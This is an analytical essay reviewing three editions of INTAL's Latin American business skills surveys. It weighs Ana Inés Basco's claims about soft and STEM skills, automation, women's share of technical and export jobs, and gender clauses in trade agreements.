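The Argentine manufacturers in *Travesía 4.0* cared most about soft skills when hiring. Basco and her colleagues asked companies in five countries similar questions for *América Latina en Movimiento* ("Latin America on the Move"), a series with three editions. She wrote the first with de Azevedo and two other co-authors, using a survey from 2018 and 2019. The second (Basco and Lavena, 2021) covered the first year of the pandemic, and the third (Garnero, Ripani and Merino, 2023) covered its aftermath. The third edition has the newest data, but Basco only coordinated it, so it is weaker evidence of her views.

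### Who answered the surveys

All three surveys covered Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, the region's five largest economies, and focused on industries with export potential. The second ran from March to November 2020 and the third from September 2022 to February 2023. Each collected answers from 500 companies, 100 per country. Managers or human resources specialists filled in an online form, and INTAL's team followed up by phone. INTAL's partner in the project is the Latin American Internet Association, through Google, which sells some of the technologies in the questionnaire, such as cloud computing.

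In the third survey, 65% of the companies had fewer than 50 employees, and about half had exported in the past year. Service companies made up 39% of the sample, up from 30% in 2020. The sample included no makers of electronics or of optical and medical instruments, which had made up 13% of the 2020 sample.

Both reports give a margin of error of five percentage points. This figure assumes random selection, but the researchers first chose companies by quota and assumed they were representative. Even with random selection, the margin for a single country would be about ten points, so small changes between editions are weak evidence of real change.

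The wording of the questions also affected the results. Companies that reported investing in research and development rose from 28% before the pandemic to 48% in 2020, and Basco and Lavena suspected that many had counted any spending on technology. Reported use of AI fell from 35% in 2020 to 16% in the third survey, although use of cloud computing rose from 55% to 78%. Garnero and colleagues doubt that AI use fell. The 2020 figure was far above the averages for advanced economies, and they suggest that some respondents had confused AI with ordinary software that uses data. The lower figure is more believable but now very dated, since the third survey ended about three months after the release of ChatGPT.

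### The skills companies wanted and lacked

The surveys listed ten skills, which Garnero and colleagues sorted into four groups. Socio-emotional skills include communication, teamwork and leadership. Cognitive skills include creativity, judgement and solving complex problems. Technical skills cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), managing resources and operating equipment. Physical skills include strength and dexterity. Basco and Lavena counted the first two groups as soft skills. Companies marked which skills were key to their business and which of those were hard to find.

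| Skills | Key, 2018/19 | Key, 2020 | Key, 2022/23 | Missing, 2018/19 | Missing, 2020 | Missing, 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-emotional | 68% | 62% | 57% | 32% | 24% | 35% |
| Cognitive | 66% | 58% | 56% | 33% | 27% | 33% |
| Technical | 71% | 56% | 50% | 32% | 27% | 35% |
| Physical | 61% | 37% | 34% | 19% | 19% | 14% |

Socio-emotional skills overtook technical ones in 2020 and stayed ahead. But fewer companies called them key in each successive survey, and they moved into first place only because technical skills fell faster. The share of companies that considered socio-emotional skills at least important rose from 84% to 88% and then 93%, while the share for technical skills slipped from 87% to 84%. Socio-emotional skills ended up ahead on both measures, but only the second supports the idea that companies came to value them more.

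The biggest change after 2020 was in hiring. In the third survey, 68% of companies had trouble finding people with the right training and skills, up from 27%. Part of this increase is because companies hired so little in 2020, when 13% had suspended recruitment and 12% had dismissed staff. The problem was most common in Argentina (83%) and least common in Chile (53%). Companies mostly blamed poor education (69%), followed by a shortage of people trained in new technology and high taxes on employment (62% each).

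Only 22% of companies offered better pay or benefits to attract staff, and 21% expanded in-house training. Use of government training programmes fell from 31% to 22%, and 39% of companies didn't know they existed. Low salary offers may explain a company's difficulty in finding engineers as much as problems in the school system do. Exporters may invest more in their staff. In the programme for a youth event in December 2021, INTAL cited a survey of exporting companies in which 52% paid for training in foreign trade, including 67% of large companies and 46% of the smallest.

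### Are soft skills safe from machines?

Basco interpreted the surveys in her interview with Chiodi, while the third was still under way. She said that STEM skills were most in demand, and that since the pandemic demand for science and technology skills had risen substantially. She said demand for manual skills had dropped considerably. She also said that the pandemic had made communication, empathy and creativity more valuable, and that these abilities are hard for robots to learn.

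The surveys clearly support her on manual skills. The share of companies that called physical skills key fell by 24 points between the first two surveys. That is more than the 21-point gap between goods companies (43%) and service companies (22%) in the third survey, so a change in the mix of companies can't easily explain it. The further three-point fall after 2020 could come mostly from the larger share of service companies.

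Her claim about STEM is less well supported. Technical skills as a group had already declined in importance in 2020, and in the third survey only 46% of companies called STEM skills key, the lowest share for any skill except physical ones. But STEM skills were among the hardest to find, and 36% of companies were short of them. Basco and Lavena had also found that companies expected demand for STEM skills to grow most after the pandemic. Basco's description of current demand therefore seems to combine a real shortage with a forecast. Staffing data give her claim some support, since the average share of staff with STEM degrees rose from 24% before the pandemic to 32% in 2020, then fell to 28%.

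Her point about robots has held up least well. Within a year, the report she coordinated described AI systems that could already do creative, artistic and moderately complex technical work, producing music, text, video and computer programs. AI can also persuade people, which is part of the survey's definition of social skills. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This suggests that AI has learned at least part of what Basco thought difficult, whether or not it feels empathy.

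Employers may nevertheless keep paying for soft skills. A sales manager persuades customers, but also decides which promises the company can keep, settles disputes between colleagues and takes the blame when a delivery is late. An employer may still need a person for those tasks after software has taken over the sales emails. Some customers will also prefer to deal with a person. Someone whose job is mainly to make the same appeal to one stranger after another looks much more exposed to automation. Persuasion could therefore become cheaper as a separate service but remain valuable as part of a wider job.

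The surveys can't show how this has turned out, because they predate most companies' experience of the new AI systems. Basco and Lavena linked the shift towards soft skills to remote work, which required people to organise themselves, communicate at a distance and make decisions alone. By the third survey, the share of companies with any staff working remotely full-time had fallen from 60% to 44%, but 59% still combined office and remote work. Companies could therefore still need these skills even if machines become good at conversation.

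Basco advised young people to learn both technical and human skills. This is still reasonable as a way to keep their options open, but not because machines can't do one of the two. Garnero and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum forecast that employers would increasingly want people who can use AI tools and analyse large amounts of data, skills that don't fit neatly into either category.

Basco returned to digital policy in 2023 with *Hacia una Agenda Digital Regional inclusiva y centrada en las personas* ("Towards an inclusive, people-centred regional digital agenda"), which she wrote with E. Iglesias Rodriguez. Garnero and colleagues cite her 2023 work when they describe how conversational AI had revived concern about jobs. Her 2025 article with Ramirez is about blockchain.

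### Women with technical degrees

The second edition also reported that 32% of employees had STEM degrees and that only 36% of those graduates were women, figures that INTAL later repeated. Basco and Lavena considered this gap especially important because companies had the most trouble finding STEM skills, so women were missing out on the jobs with the most openings.

Basco and Lavena's 36% figure is inconsistent with their finding that women with STEM degrees made up 14% of all employees, which would make women 44% of the STEM graduates. Garnero and colleagues give 45% for the same 2020 survey. The two editions may have averaged the companies' answers differently, but neither explains the discrepancy.

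This matters because women's share in the third survey was 38%, which is a sharp fall from 45% but a slight rise from 36%. Garnero and colleagues saw a fall and concluded that cuts in technical staff had mostly affected women. They also give a share of only 26% before the pandemic, and a jump from 26% to 45% in a year or two is hard to believe. The trend is unclear, and the safest conclusion is that men held most of these jobs in all three surveys.

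To bring more women into technical jobs, Basco proposed gender quotas and policies that make it easier to combine work with caregiving. Part of the problem starts before hiring, since women are only about 30% of the region's STEM graduates, according to research cited by Garnero and colleagues. If all employers had to fill half their technical jobs with women, many would compete for the same small group. Quotas would have more effect over time if more women also studied these subjects. Care policies could help sooner by helping women who already have STEM degrees stay employed.

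### Women in export jobs and businesses

Basco sees a similar gap in trade, where women hold only 30% of export jobs in Latin America, compared with 40% of formal jobs overall. She told Chiodi that exporting generally offers better pay and conditions, so women are underrepresented where they could gain most. Women also make up only 15% of the entrepreneurs who export. She attributed this to regulation, bias, weaker business networks, less access to credit and the time women spend on unpaid work at home.

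Another possible explanation is that women own few businesses. An IDB Group study from 2021 found that women owned 14% of companies and held 15% of management positions. If its figures are comparable with Basco's, women who own companies are about as likely to export as men who own them. In that case, help with starting and financing businesses would do more for women than export promotion. Basco's list of obstacles supports this, because limited access to credit and networks, along with unpaid housework, holds back a business whether or not it sells abroad.

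Among the companies that Basco and Lavena surveyed, women made up 39% of STEM graduates at exporters and 32% at other companies, so exporting itself doesn't seem to keep out women with STEM degrees. Women's share of export jobs also depends largely on which industries export. A country that exports mainly minerals, for example, will have few women in export jobs if its mines employ few women.

Basco proposed that countries bring more women into industries that already export, such as mining, energy and knowledge-based services, and find ways to export more from fields where many women already work, such as health and education. An advantage of the second approach is that the workers already have the skills. But much of health care and teaching requires the patient or student to be present, and governments employ many of the people who provide it. Online courses or remote diagnosis could grow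 without creating many jobs for nurses and schoolteachers.

The first approach can also fall short, because moving women into a growing export industry doesn't guarantee them its better jobs. Guitart and colleagues (2022), cited by Garnero and colleagues, found that the few women in Argentina's software industry tend to work in less technically complex roles and use the most valued technologies less, which exposes them to lower pay. In Brazil, the gender gap is wider in fintech and digital banking than in traditional banks.

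### Can trade agreements help?

Basco also wanted to change trade agreements. Governments in the region began adding gender chapters to them in the 2010s, but she considered the chapters too general. She wanted binding commitments on specific issues, and a place in the negotiations for women exporters and gender experts. She also called for studies to estimate each agreement's impact on women before it takes effect and to measure it afterwards.

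The best argument for this is that an agreement can widen inequality without mentioning women. If it opens a foreign market for minerals while cheaper imports close clothing factories, men may get most of the new mining jobs while women lose most of the factory jobs. A study done in advance could identify the threatened jobs while negotiators can still phase in tariff cuts more slowly or set aside money for retraining. There is also some precedent for specific clauses changing outcomes. Chelala and Martínez-Zarzoso found higher technology exports among countries whose agreements covered technology transfer.

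That precedent is only partly relevant, because technology exports are themselves trade, while the main obstacles on Basco's list are domestic. A government doesn't need a treaty to build nurseries or change its lending rules. A treaty could make it harder for the next government to reverse such policies, but only if the other country is willing to enforce the clause. If the penalty were a higher tariff, enforcement could also eliminate jobs at the very exporters that Basco wanted to employ more women.

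Basco gave no example of an agreement that had raised women's share of export jobs. She saw some progress for women as entrepreneurs since the 1990s but none for them as workers. This could be because gender chapters have been too weak, as she argued, or because trade agreements are the wrong tool. The follow-up studies she proposed could help to settle the question if they compare industries the agreement affected with similar ones it didn't. Of her proposals for trade agreements, the impact studies have the strongest case, since they cost little and would be useful even if binding clauses didn't work.
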